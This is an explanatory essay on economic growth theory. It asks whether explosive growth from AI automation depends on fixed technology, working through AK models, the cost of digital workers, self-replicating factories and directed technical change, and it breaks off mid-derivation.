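# Does explosive growth from automation depend on fixed technology? Growth models with constant and improving technology

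## Growth models, automation and two meanings of explosive growth

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Since about 1900, output per person in the richest countries has grown by roughly 2% a year, and economists have built most growth models to explain this steady rate. A smaller literature is about how the growth rate would change if machines could do all, or nearly all, of the work people do now. In many of its models, growth becomes at least ten times faster than today's, which writers on the subject call explosive growth.

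The simplest argument for explosive growth from automation holds technology constant. Machines that can do every job can also build more machines, which build more in turn, so output rises with the stock of machines even if nobody invents anything. Other versions let technology improve at the same time, either at an assumed rate or through research done by machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey this literature and distinguish machines that replicate themselves from machines that improve themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give one argument with improving technology and one with fixed technology. Working out whether the conclusion depends on fixed technology, and what happens to growth when technology improves too, requires some growth theory and a definition of "explosive".

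### Output from machines and workers

A growth model starts from a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The standard one has two inputs: capital, K, which covers machines, buildings and equipment, and labour, L, the work of people. Output Y is then

Y = A · F(K, L)

where A stands for technology, meaning how much output a given quantity of inputs yields. Suppose a bakery with two ovens and four bakers turns out 400 loaves a day, and a better way of organising the shifts brings that to 440 with the same ovens and bakers. Its A has risen by 10%. "Fixed technology" means that A is constant, and "improving technology" means that A rises.

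An improvement may help one input more than the other, so Trammell and Korinek write the function as F(AK, BL), with one technology term for each input. A rise in A is capital-augmenting, which means it acts as if there were more machines, as when new software lets one robot do the work of two. A rise in B is labour-augmenting and acts as if there were more workers, as when a spreadsheet lets one bookkeeper handle the accounts of two firms.

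The capital stock changes through saving and depreciation. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the usual equation:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ is the share of the capital stock that wears out each year. Suppose an economy has 300 units of machines and produces 100 units of output a year, with s at 20% and δ at 5%. It adds 20 units of machines and loses 15, so it ends the year with 305.

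Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that investing output can increase its stock. Human labour is not accumulable today, since a haulage firm can buy another lorry but cannot create another adult driver. According to Davidson, labour was accumulable for most of history because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop ended around 1880 in the leading economies, because families there began to have fewer children as output rose. Erdil and Besiroglu use the fact that labour is not accumulable to explain why automation might differ from electricity or the car. Labour is a main driver of production, but investment cannot increase it, and machines that replace workers would remove that restriction.

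Returns to scale describe how output changes when a given set of inputs doubles. Returns are constant if output also doubles, increasing if it more than doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles. The usual argument for constant returns to capital and labour is a thought experiment. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the longer first version of the same survey, imagine a second earth with the same workers and machines, which would presumably produce as much as the first. The same economy can have constant returns to capital and labour but increasing returns to capital, labour and technology together. In the formula above, doubling K and L doubles output, but doubling A as well quadruples it.

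The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input replaces another. If the price of machines falls by 1% relative to wages, and firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by 0.5% in response, the elasticity is 0.5. It is zero for left and right shoes, because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price. Inputs with an elasticity below one are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Inputs with an elasticity above one are gross substitutes, and either can largely replace the other. Trammell and Korinek give examples from household spending. Food and other goods are complements, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods and handmade goods are substitutes, so people spent a larger share on factory goods as these became plentiful. The estimates they rely on put today's elasticity between capital and labour as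 a whole at one or less.

### Why growth needs better technology today

If an economy with fixed technology and a fixed workforce keeps adding machines, the first ones raise output a lot. Eventually, in Davidson's illustration, the workers are fully occupied with the machines they already have, and another one adds very little. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, both technology terms equal one, and labour is fixed at 100 units, the standard constant-elasticity production function reduces to Y = KL/(K + L). Output is then 50 with 100 units of capital, about 67 with 200, and 80 with 400. With 10,000 units it is still only about 99, and no amount of capital can raise it to 100.

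Depreciation stops the process well before that ceiling. With a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%, the economy stops growing at 300 units of capital and 75 of output, because the 15 units it invests each year only replace the 15 that wear out. If people saved 40% instead, capital would climb to 700 and output to 87.5, and then growth would stop again. Higher saving therefore raises the level of output but makes it grow only temporarily.

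The result does not require an elasticity below one. An elasticity of exactly one is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs, such as K^⅓ × L^⅔. Output then has no ceiling as capital increases, but each addition to capital still yields less than the one before, so growth slows towards zero if machines last for ever and stops altogether if they wear out. Capital accumulation can sustain growth on its own only if the elasticity is above one.

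While labour is the bottleneck, capital-augmenting technology cannot sustain growth, because it acts like more capital and the 100 units of labour still limit output. Labour-augmenting technology raises that limit. If B rises by 2% a year, the same people do the work of a workforce that grows by 2% a year, so capital can grow at that rate without outpacing effective labour, and output grows with it. Since the number of people is constant, output per person also rises by 2% a year. This requires people to save enough for capital to keep up. Otherwise, capital becomes the scarce input and its accumulation determines the growth rate.

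Trammell and Korinek think this is roughly what happened in the developed world after the Industrial Revolution, with labour-augmenting technology improving at about 2% a year. They suggest that progress took this form because capital accumulates along with output but labour does not, so labour tends to be the scarcer input and inventors earn more by augmenting it.

Economists cannot observe B directly, so they infer it from output and inputs. The division of income supports the inference. In developed countries, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital has stayed near one third. If capital had grown while effective labour stayed fixed, and the two were gross complements, capital's share should have fallen. In the example above, it falls from a half at 100 units of capital to a quarter at 300. The steady share is consistent with effective labour having kept pace with capital.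 The link between lasting growth and invention is now widely accepted. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) records that the year's prize went to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for explaining "innovation-driven economic growth".

All of this assumes that people do the work. Once machines can do it, investment can increase L, so the argument that growth must stop without invention loses its main premise.

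### A speed and a shape

Writers use "explosive growth" in more than one sense. Davidson defined it in 2021 by its speed, as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same threshold, but they require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count.

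*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "explosive" to mean superexponential growth, in which the yearly percentage rate keeps rising. Tom Davidson is the first author of both works, so the usage in his own writing changed in five years.

Neither meaning implies the other. An economy growing at a constant 35% a year would pass the 30% threshold and double in size about every two years and four months, but it would not be explosive in the second sense. Trammell and Korinek's earlier version would classify it as a permanent increase in the growth rate, alongside the Industrial Revolution, and not as a growth explosion. An economy growing at 2% whose growth rate rises by a hundredth of its value each year, to 2.02%, then 2.0402%, is explosive in the second sense from the start, but would need about 270 years to reach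 30% growth.

From here on, "explosive growth" means the threshold of 30% a year, and growth whose rate keeps rising is "accelerating growth".

Accelerating growth comes in two main forms, which Aghion, Jones and Jones call Type I and Type II growth explosions. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is what mathematicians mean by a singularity. Popular writing on the "singularity" has long mixed the two. Aghion and colleagues read Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay as predicting a Type II explosion and Ray Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 as predicting a Type I explosion.

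The standard example of Type I is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially. Type II is hyperbolic growth, which arises when the yearly addition to output is proportional to output raised to a power above one, so the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. The table follows three invented economies that all start with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 10% a year, compounded continuously. In the second, the growth rate rises by 2% of itself each year. In the third, it doubles each time output grows sixteenfold, which corresponds to a power of 1.25. Each cell gives output, with the current growth rate in brackets.

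| Year | Constant exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 10 | 2.7 (10%) | 3.0 (12%) | 3.2 (13%) |
| 20 | 7.4 (10%) | 12 (15%) | 16 (20%) |
| 30 | 20 (10%) | 61 (18%) | 256 (40%) |
| 39 | 49 (10%) | 368 (22%) | 2.56 million (400%) |
| 40 | 55 (10%) | 458 (22%) | no finite value |

For the first ten years, the paths are hard to tell apart with ordinary economic data. The growth rate passes 30% after about 27 years in the hyperbolic economy and after about 55 in the double-exponential one, but never in the first economy.

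A quantity can become infinite in a finite time if its growth rate rises fast enough. Trammell and Korinek give a case in which each doubling of the technology level also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes one period, the second takes half a period, the third a quarter, and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 2, so infinitely many doublings occur before the second period ends.

Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that no real economy could do this, and add that physics also rules out exponential growth for ever. They treat the curves as descriptions of a stretch of time, after which land, energy or something else limits growth. A curve of the hyperbolic type fits the long-run series that Davidson uses well. In that series, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If extended, the curve reaches infinity by 2047.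 However, the older figures are rough, and economists dispute how far to rely on them. The better data, for output per person in the leading countries since 1900, show no acceleration.

### Three assumptions about technology

Growth models that include automation differ in what they assume about A, and there are three main options.

The first is to hold technology fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu do this in their second argument, where A is constant and only the stocks of machines and of digital workers (AI systems that do the work of people) can grow. A robot built in year twenty is then as good, and as costly to make, as one built in year one. Few people expect that to happen, but the assumption is useful because it isolates the effect of accumulation.

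A modeller can also treat technological progress as exogenous, meaning that technology improves at a rate chosen in advance, such as 1% a year, whatever happens to output, saving or the number of researchers. Most of the studies Davidson found that project world output to 2100 do this, typically with a constant exponential rate. Such models can describe 2% growth but cannot explain where it comes from, and they don't allow technology to improve faster as the economy becomes richer or more automated.

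The remaining option is to make technology endogenous, so that the model itself produces it. Part of the economy's labour or capital goes into research, research raises A, and a higher A raises output, some of which can pay for more research. In a semi-endogenous growth model, ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. This matches recent decades, in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth of output per person held roughly constant. Machines may now take over production, research or both, and full automation of one does not imply full automation of the other. Davidson points out that bringing more inputs inside a model in this way lets it explain more of the world but also gives critics more to dispute.

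## Fixed technology: growth from machines that build more machines

To show what accumulation can do with fixed technology after full automation of production, Trammell and Korinek take the extreme case in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Each machine adds A units of output a year and each worker adds B, regardless of how many machines and workers there are. Building a machine takes one unit of output, so A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

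### A constant growth rate

With this production function, the capital equation dK/dt = sY − δK becomes

dK/dt = (sA − δ)K + sBL

The term sBL is the part of the workers' output that goes into investment, and it is constant because technology and the workforce are fixed. The term (sA − δ)K is what the existing machines add to their own number after replacing those that wear out, and it grows with the stock. If sA is greater than δ, the workers' contribution eventually becomes negligible, and capital and output grow at rate sA − δ. Labour's share of income, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero.

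Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit a year without machines. Then a machine becomes available that can do any job and produces two units a year. If people save 20% of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the eventual growth rate is 0.2 × 2 − 0.05, or 35%, compounded continuously.

| Year | Machines | Output | Labour's share | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 40% |
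| 5 | 272 | 643 | 16% | 35.8% |
| 10 | 1,835 | 3,770 | 2.7% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 62,600 | 125,300 | 0.1% | 35.0% |

Growth starts at 40% because there are no machines to wear out yet, then settles at 35%. It stays there because a stock of machines a thousand times larger adds a thousand times as many new machines, which is the same percentage. This economy is above the threshold for explosive growth from the start, but its growth rate never rises.

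Each worker still earns one unit a year at the end, and labour's share of income shrinks only because the rest of the economy grows. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, Trammell and Korinek find that wages rise rapidly along with output, although labour's share still goes to zero.

With self-replicating machines, higher saving permanently raises the growth rate, not just the level of output, so the example economy would grow by 75% a year if people saved 40% of output. Trammell and Korinek note that automation could raise or lower saving. Saving might rise, for instance, because income would shift towards owners of capital, who currently save more than wage earners. But people cannot save more than 100% of output, so the long-run growth rate has a ceiling of A − δ, which only better technology can raise.

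Full automation does not guarantee fast growth either. In 2019, the United States had about $70 trillion of capital and produced $20 trillion of output, or 29 cents a year for each dollar of capital. If A were 0.29, the saving and depreciation rates in the example would give growth of less than 1% a year. Growth of 30% requires an A of at least 1.75, which means a machine must produce at least 1.75 times its own cost every year. With fixed technology, explosive growth therefore depends mostly on how cheap the machines are.

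The constant rate also depends on constant returns to scale. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu says that estimates for the US economy show roughly constant returns to capital and labour, or slightly worse. If they are slightly worse, growth with fixed technology slows as the economy gets larger.

### Buying digital workers

Erdil and Besiroglu put a price on the machines. Their production function is

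Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

where L counts human and digital workers together and K is all other capital. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, in which growth would fade if the workforce were fixed. But a firm can now buy a digital worker for c dollars, so savings can expand both inputs at once, and doubling both doubles output.

Growth is fastest in the long run if investment follows the exponents, with 70% going to digital workers and 30% to other capital. Both stocks then grow at the same rate as output. Before depreciation, that rate is

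g = 0.54 · A · s / c^0.7

The appendix to the paper works out A from American figures for 2019: output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. In the units of the model, A comes to about 2,337. Setting g to at least 30% and solving for the cost of a digital worker gives

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

If people saved everything they produced, a digital worker could cost up to $150,000. If they save 20%, the limit is about $15,000. At that price, each dollar invested in the mix of digital workers and other capital yields about $1.50 of output a year, of which about 30 cents is reinvested. This is the AK model again, with A about five times the 29 cents above.

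Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, so a saving rate of about 20% would be just enough. Western countries have saved at around that rate, and several East Asian countries have saved at much higher rates. But if both stocks wore out at 30% a year, the required saving rate would double to 40%. Delays between saving and new capacity also matter near the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the resulting loss of growth as minor, but in their equations an average lag of one year reduces growth from 30% to about 24%.

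### The price of a digital worker

The $15,000 figure comes from the price of chips and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, was 10^15 operations a second. In 2023, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip cost about $30,000. Erdil and Besiroglu add another $30,000 for three years of energy and assume that the chip runs at 40% of its top speed, which makes it equivalent to 1.6 brains. Over those three years, one brain's work costs $12,500 a year, which they round to $15,000.

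On this measure, prices have hardly moved. *AI industrial takeoff*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts a server with eight current chips at $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the data centre. The server performs about 30 × 10^15 operations a second, so with the same assumptions about speed and lifetime, a year of one brain's work costs about $12,000 before electricity. The limit of $150,000 does not depend on chip prices, so only the required saving rate changes, falling from 20% to about 17%. Erdil and Besiroglu had expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years. The comparison is rough, though, because the two totals include different costs.

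Two other adjustments are larger. First, the growth equation uses the one-off price of adding a worker to the stock, whereas $12,000 buys only a year of work. The one-off price is about $35,000 for a digital worker that computes day and night. Second, the $150,000 limit is based on the output of human employees, who work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Matching only those hours takes about $8,000 of hardware. Saving 13% of output would then be enough if the chips lasted forever, and a little over 20% if a third of them wore out each year. The original 20% is still about right because the two adjustments partly offset each other.

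Uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain matters far more than any of this. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second makes a digital worker ten times as expensive, at $150,000. People would then have to save their entire output to reach 30% growth, and saving 20% would give only about 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current prices. The cost could also be much lower, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. These figures all assume that AI software will be as efficient as the brain, and that a huge rise in demand for chips will not push up their price.

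The calculation also leaves out robots, which physical work would require. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each but do not add them to the cost. According to *AI industrial takeoff*, humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but mass production could plausibly bring them below $100,000. The paper's central assumption is $30,000. The table applies the growth equation, before depreciation, to a range of costs. The two rows with robots assume one robot for each digital worker.

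| Cost of a digital worker | Growth with 20% saving | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 (hardware for human working hours, 2026) | 47% | 13% |
| $15,000 (Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate) | 30% | 20% |
| $45,000 (with a $30,000 robot) | 14% | 43% |
| $115,000 (with a $100,000 robot) | 7% | 83% |
| $150,000 (high estimate for the brain, no robot) | 6% | 100% |

The rows with robots are pessimistic because many jobs can be done without one, and a robot that works almost round the clock can cover the hours of four employees, which lowers the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $25,000 per worker replaced. Even so, the cost of robots could determine whether growth passes 30%, and Erdil and Besiroglu list it among their open questions.

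### How fast factories could copy themselves

A production function with two inputs leaves out the long supply chains that machines come from. A factory requires steel, concrete and machinery, and the steel requires ore, coal and electricity. *AI industrial takeoff* replaces the single number A with American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and adds data on the equipment each sector uses and how fast it wears out. In the model, robots and computers take over all the work, but technology does not otherwise improve.

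From these data, the analysis calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which all sectors can grow together if the economy reinvests its entire output. It corresponds to the ceiling A − δ in the simple model. With robots at $30,000, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and factories running as intensively as in a national emergency, the economy would double in less than a year. If robots were ten times as expensive, each worker required ten times the computation, and factories ran only as much as they do today, it would double in just over two years. People would consume part of the output rather than reinvest it all, and moderate saving rates also give a doubling time of around two years, or growth of about 40% a year.

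These rates are much higher than one would expect from 29 cents of output per dollar of capital. Part of the difference comes from running factories for longer hours, and the rest comes from what the economy produces. Much of today's capital stock does not help to make machines, while the fastest-growing economy consists mostly of mining, metals, machinery and construction. By the analysis's estimate, the United States would need several years to reach that mix, so it would grow at the headline rate only at the end of that transition.

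Construction delays lower the growth rate but do not change the conclusion. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials sit idle for six months and the last for almost no time, so the average wait is about three months. One reader thought chip production was a more serious obstacle because it is very complex and slow to expand. The author replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that building more capacity at once can make up for long lead times, but had not studied that sector in detail.

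Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar figure by other methods in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They estimate that robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology if AI did all the thinking. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Davidson commented on the input-output work.

Existing robot production provides little evidence either way. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, according to *The Industrial Explosion*. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that firms made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. But people run these factories, and a tiny industry can grow very quickly by drawing workers and parts from the rest of the economy, which an economy consisting mostly of robot factories could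 not do.

### More goods or better goods

With fixed technology, copying workers may give people only more of the same goods. When the human population doubles, output can double without anyone becoming richer, because there are twice as many consumers. Digital workers are not consumers in the model, so all the extra consumption goes to the existing population. If output rises tenfold, each person must find a use for ten times as much of what the economy already makes, such as cars, meals and haircuts. Much of past growth consisted instead of new and better products.

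Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this objection, and they expect explosive growth to be significantly harder to achieve if AI cannot speed up research. But they reply that people can become much richer without new technology. In most countries, they argue, output would have to rise by orders of magnitude for the average person to live as well as the wealthiest residents, and everything those residents buy already exists.

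The reply makes a period of explosive growth plausible and suggests how long it might last. At 30% a year, output rises tenfold in less than nine years and a hundredfold in less than eighteen. After that, the average person would have caught up with today's very rich, and further growth would need new products or demand for even more of the old ones. Extra workers also cannot produce more of some things the wealthiest buy, such as houses in the best part of a city. But consumers need not be the only buyers. When a reader of *AI industrial takeoff* asked who would want so many goods, others replied that an arms race or a vast building project could absorb any amount of output.

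### Automating only the production of machines

Rapid growth does not require machines that replace people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek describe a variant from Mookherjee and Ray (2022) in which machines can build machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people. If s is the share of machines that work at building more machines, the stock follows

dK/dt = sAK − δK

and grows at the constant rate sA − δ, as in the AK model. The remaining machines work with people to produce consumer goods, for instance according to

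C = ((1 − s)K)^⅓ · L^⅔

Consumption then grows at a third of the rate of the machine stock. Each new machine is less useful to the workers than the one before, but growth continues because machines never run into diminishing returns in building one another. Labour's share of income from consumer goods stays at two thirds, instead of falling towards zero as it does when machines replace people in every sector.

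Explosive growth in consumption is hard to achieve in this economy. For consumption to grow by 30% a year, the number of machines would have to grow by a factor of about 2.2 (1.3 cubed) every year. That is close to the fastest rate in the input-output analysis, which was calculated assuming that nobody consumes anything.

The outcome also depends on the elasticity being exactly one in producing consumer goods. If it is below one, labour limits consumption, and with fixed technology people would eventually stop benefiting from the growing stock of machines. If it is above one, labour's share falls to zero after all. Trammell and Korinek set the variant aside for this reason, though they note that it resembles recent decades, when manufacturing came to rely more on capital while demand for service workers remained high.

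### Signs in economic data

Most evidence suggests that machines and workers are still gross complements, which would rule out growth from machines alone. Trammell and Korinek base their view of today's elasticity on *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, a 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2020 analysis by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke of earlier American estimates, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman argued in 2014 that capital and labour are already gross substitutes, but this is a minority view. All these estimates describe existing machines, so we cannot infer from them how well future ones would replace people.

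In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) therefore proposed six tests of whether the economy is approaching a "singularity", which he defined in the 2017 draft as growth above 20% a year. His model assumes that information technology keeps improving, so some of the tests would miss a takeoff with fixed technology. For each test, the table gives the draft's result, based on American data up to about 2015, and whether growth from accumulation alone would pass.

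| Sign | Result | Expected with fixed technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Yes |
| Productivity growth rising | No | Only in output per worker |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes | Yes |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | No, the ratio settles at 1/A |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | Yes | Yes, if digital workers do much of the work |
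| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | No | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would not reach 80% until about 2100. In his simulations, rapid growth becomes obvious only above that level. He also warned that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise. But extrapolating a trend gives weak evidence about a sudden change. In the example at the start, capital's share goes from nothing to 84% in five years.

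More recent data have led to similar conclusions. Trammell and Korinek wrote in September 2025 that an update of the tests, then still in progress, left Nordhaus's conclusions unchanged. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which includes work by Trammell, follows twelve indicators monthly. In mid-2026 it found "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Seven indicators were neutral, including the growth of output and of output per worker. Three gave mild evidence for a takeoff, including electricity generation and the share of computers in business equipment.

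The two indicators with strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both ratings need some care because these trends began long before modern AI. The lab compares recent values with each indicator's level in 2010, so the mere continuation of an older trend can count as strong evidence.

Two of the neutral indicators come closest to testing whether machines have begun to build machines. They measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting the whole supply chain. If machines did all the work of making more machines, the share for those machines would be 100%. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak from earlier this century. Trammell and Korinek likewise found little sign of self-replication in the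 supply chains for robots and computer equipment, so even the narrower form of automation that Mookherjee and Ray describe does not appear to have started.

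## Technology that improves from outside the model

With fixed technology, an economy of self-replicating machines grows at a constant rate because each machine adds the same number of new ones each year. If technology improves, the number each machine adds rises every year. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. In the simplest of these models, the improvement comes from outside the model.

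### A growth rate that keeps rising

If machines never wear out and the output of the workers is negligible, the stock of machines grows at rate sA. If A rises at rate g, this growth rate rises at rate g too, and the stock after t years is

K(t) = K₀ · exp[sA₀(e^(gt) − 1)/g]

This is double-exponential growth, with one exponential inside another.

Suppose the number of machines grows by 10% a year at first and A improves by 2% a year. The growth rate of machines doubles in about 35 years. After 30 years there are about 61 times as many machines, compared with 20 times as many with fixed technology. Each machine is also 1.8 times as productive by then, so output rises 111-fold. The table shows how much these results depend on the rate of improvement.

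| Yearly improvement in A | Growth in machines over 30 years | Years until output grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20-fold | never |
| 1% | 33-fold | 106 |
| 2% | 61-fold | 51 |
| 5% | 1,060-fold | 18 |
| 10% | 194-million-fold | 7 |

When technology improves by 2% a year, growth accelerates slowly. An economy growing at a constant 35%, like the one with cheap machines in the previous section, would stay larger than this one for about a century if both started at the same size. For decades, then, the initial cost of the machines matters more than whether they improve.

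Depreciation lowers the growth rate but makes it double sooner. If 5% of the machines wear out each year, growth starts at 5% instead of 10%, but reaches 10% after 20 years because sA rises while the rate of wear stays the same. An economy that starts with 29 cents of output per dollar of capital, as America had in 2019, and saves 20% would need almost 90 years of improvement at 2% a year to reach explosive growth.

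In these calculations, technology (A) improves at a constant percentage rate, even when the economy is a thousand times larger. This seems odd if machines can also do research, although some theories limit the speed of progress.

### Whether people would save less

Since the growth rate is s times A, a falling saving rate could cancel the improvement in A. As Erdil and Besiroglu mention, there is reason to expect saving to fall, because people who know they will be much richer later want to spend some of that wealth now. In the example, saving would have to fall from 20% of output to 11% over 30 years to keep machines growing at 10%.

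Trammell and Korinek examine this with the Euler equation, the standard rule for how an investor spreads consumption over time:

growth rate of consumption = (A − ρ)/η

A is also the interest rate here, because a unit of output invested in a machine yields A units a year. The discount rate ρ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a sixteenth if η is 4.

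Suppose A starts at 0.5, ρ is 2% and η is 4. Consumption grows by 12% a year at first, and by 24.5% a year once A has doubled. The saving rate on this path starts at about 20% and climbs towards 25%. For any constant η above one, the saving rate tends to 1/η. People with a high η therefore save less, and their economy grows more slowly. Their saving does not fall to zero, because the rising interest rate keeps increasing the reward for waiting even though they want to spend early, so growth still accelerates.

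The one exception is that η itself may rise without limit as people get richer. To hold consumption growth at 12% in the example, η would have to double about every 35 years, during which consumption would rise about 64-fold. That is not an extreme degree of satiation. If η rose in proportion to consumption, consumption growth would eventually settle at 2% a year, the rate at which the machines improve. Satiation presumably depends on what people can buy, so better technology may slow it by bringing new products as well as cheaper machines.

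The equation also describes an investor with a long horizon. Trammell and Korinek cite several models, the earliest by Sachs and Kotlikoff in 2012, in which retirees own most of the capital and want to spend it soon. Saving could fall much further in such an economy, though people who kept saving would own a growing share of the machines.

### Better machines or better workers

The acceleration requires capital-augmenting technology. Most progress since the Industrial Revolution seems to have been labour-augmenting, and if progress stayed labour-augmenting after full automation, it would hardly affect growth. The fixed-technology economy in the previous section had 100 workers and an output of about 125,000 after 20 years. If labour-augmenting technology had improved by 2% a year, the workers would have been producing about 149 units by then instead of 100.

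Before automation, steady growth requires labour-augmenting technological progress, as Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961. Jones and Scrimgeour (2004) state the result precisely in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*. If output per worker grows at a constant rate for ever, and capital and labour each keep a constant, positive share of income, then technology can be described as purely labour-augmenting and improving at that same rate.

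The reason is again diminishing returns to capital, which set in unless effective labour grows as fast as the stock of machines. In the example economy with an elasticity of 0.5, output settled at 75 with 300 units of capital. Doubling labour-augmenting technology would eventually raise output to 150 and capital to 600, whereas doubling capital-augmenting technology would raise output only to 87.5.

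The theorem is limited in two ways. First, in the Cobb-Douglas case, improving machines is equivalent to improving workers. If the exponents are one third for capital and two thirds for labor, a 2% improvement in machines has the same effect as a 1% improvement in workers. Second, the theorem requires the shares of both capital and labor to stay above zero. Jones and Scrimgeour explain that this requirement is mainly there to exclude models in which output is proportional to capital. Full automation leads to that kind of model, so the theorem gives no reason to expect growth to stay steady afterwards.

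The theorem also does not explain why inventors would choose to augment labour. In *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2003) attributes the choice to profit. In his model, scientists can invent goods made with labour or goods made with capital. The return to inventing labour-made goods is proportional to workers' total income, and the return to inventing capital-made goods is proportional to capital owners' total income.

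If the elasticity of substitution is below one, these incentives are self-correcting. When capital's share of income is high, scientists turn to capital-augmenting inventions. These make effective capital more plentiful, which lowers capital's share because the scarcer input earns the larger share. Saving keeps adding to the capital stock while the number of workers stays fixed, so in the long run all net progress is labour-augmenting. Scientists still do some capital-augmenting research, but only enough to replace techniques that become obsolete.

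Acemoglu's account fits some of the history. Labour's share of income is steady in the long run, but in the United States and France it changed a lot over ten or twenty years. In several European countries, wages and labour's share rose sharply from the late 1960s, and the share then fell in the 1980s while unemployment kept rising. In the model, a push for higher wages produces this pattern because technology adjusts after a delay and restores the old division of income.

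The model's weak point is its assumption that each labour-augmenting invention makes further labour-augmenting inventions easier without helping capital-augmenting research as much. If discoveries of either kind help both kinds of research equally, the model has no path of steady growth. Patents tend to cite others from the same industry, but Acemoglu knew of no evidence that distinguished labour-augmenting from capital-augmenting inventions.

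If the elasticity is above one, the same incentives reinforce themselves. An increase in effective capital raises capital's share of income, which attracts more scientists to capital-augmenting research, which increases effective capital further. Steady growth is still possible in principle, but any small disturbance moves the economy away from it. The economy can then take one of two paths. On the first, all scientists work on capital-augmenting technology and growth accelerates. On the second, progress is labour-augmenting and consumption grows at a constant rate, faster than capital.

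Trammell and Korinek draw on this work to argue that inventors would concentrate on capital-augmenting technology after full automation, provided that both kinds of progress are equally costly. Acemoglu's second path shows that a high elasticity alone does not guarantee this. In the version of his model that he could solve fully, the outcome depends on how advanced capital-augmenting technology is at the start. But an economy whose machines already multiply quickly would probably accelerate, since capital's share of its income would be rising even with fixed technology.

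In Mookherjee and Ray's economy, only the production of machines is automated, and consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the machine stock's growth rate. Consumption therefore accelerates there too as A rises.

### Robots that never improve

Improving technology can also bring full automation about, even if the robots themselves never get better or cheaper. Economists have known at least since H. J. Habakkuk's work in 1962 that high wages encourage firms to automate. Trammell and Korinek apply the idea to a robot that can do any job, using the production function

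Y = A · (zK)^α · (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

Here z is the share of capital that is ordinary equipment, and the rest is robots. A unit of capital spent on robots does the work of θ people, so a robot that replaces one worker costs 1/θ units of capital. Unlike in the earlier equations, A raises the productivity of every input.

At first, robots cost more than they are worth, so z is 1 and the economy grows in the ordinary way. As A rises, wages rise, while the return on equipment stays constant because capital accumulates along with output. A unit of capital earns αY/K as equipment. As robots, it would earn θ times the wage, or θ(1 − α)Y/L. Robots therefore start to pay when

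K/L > α/((1 − α)θ)

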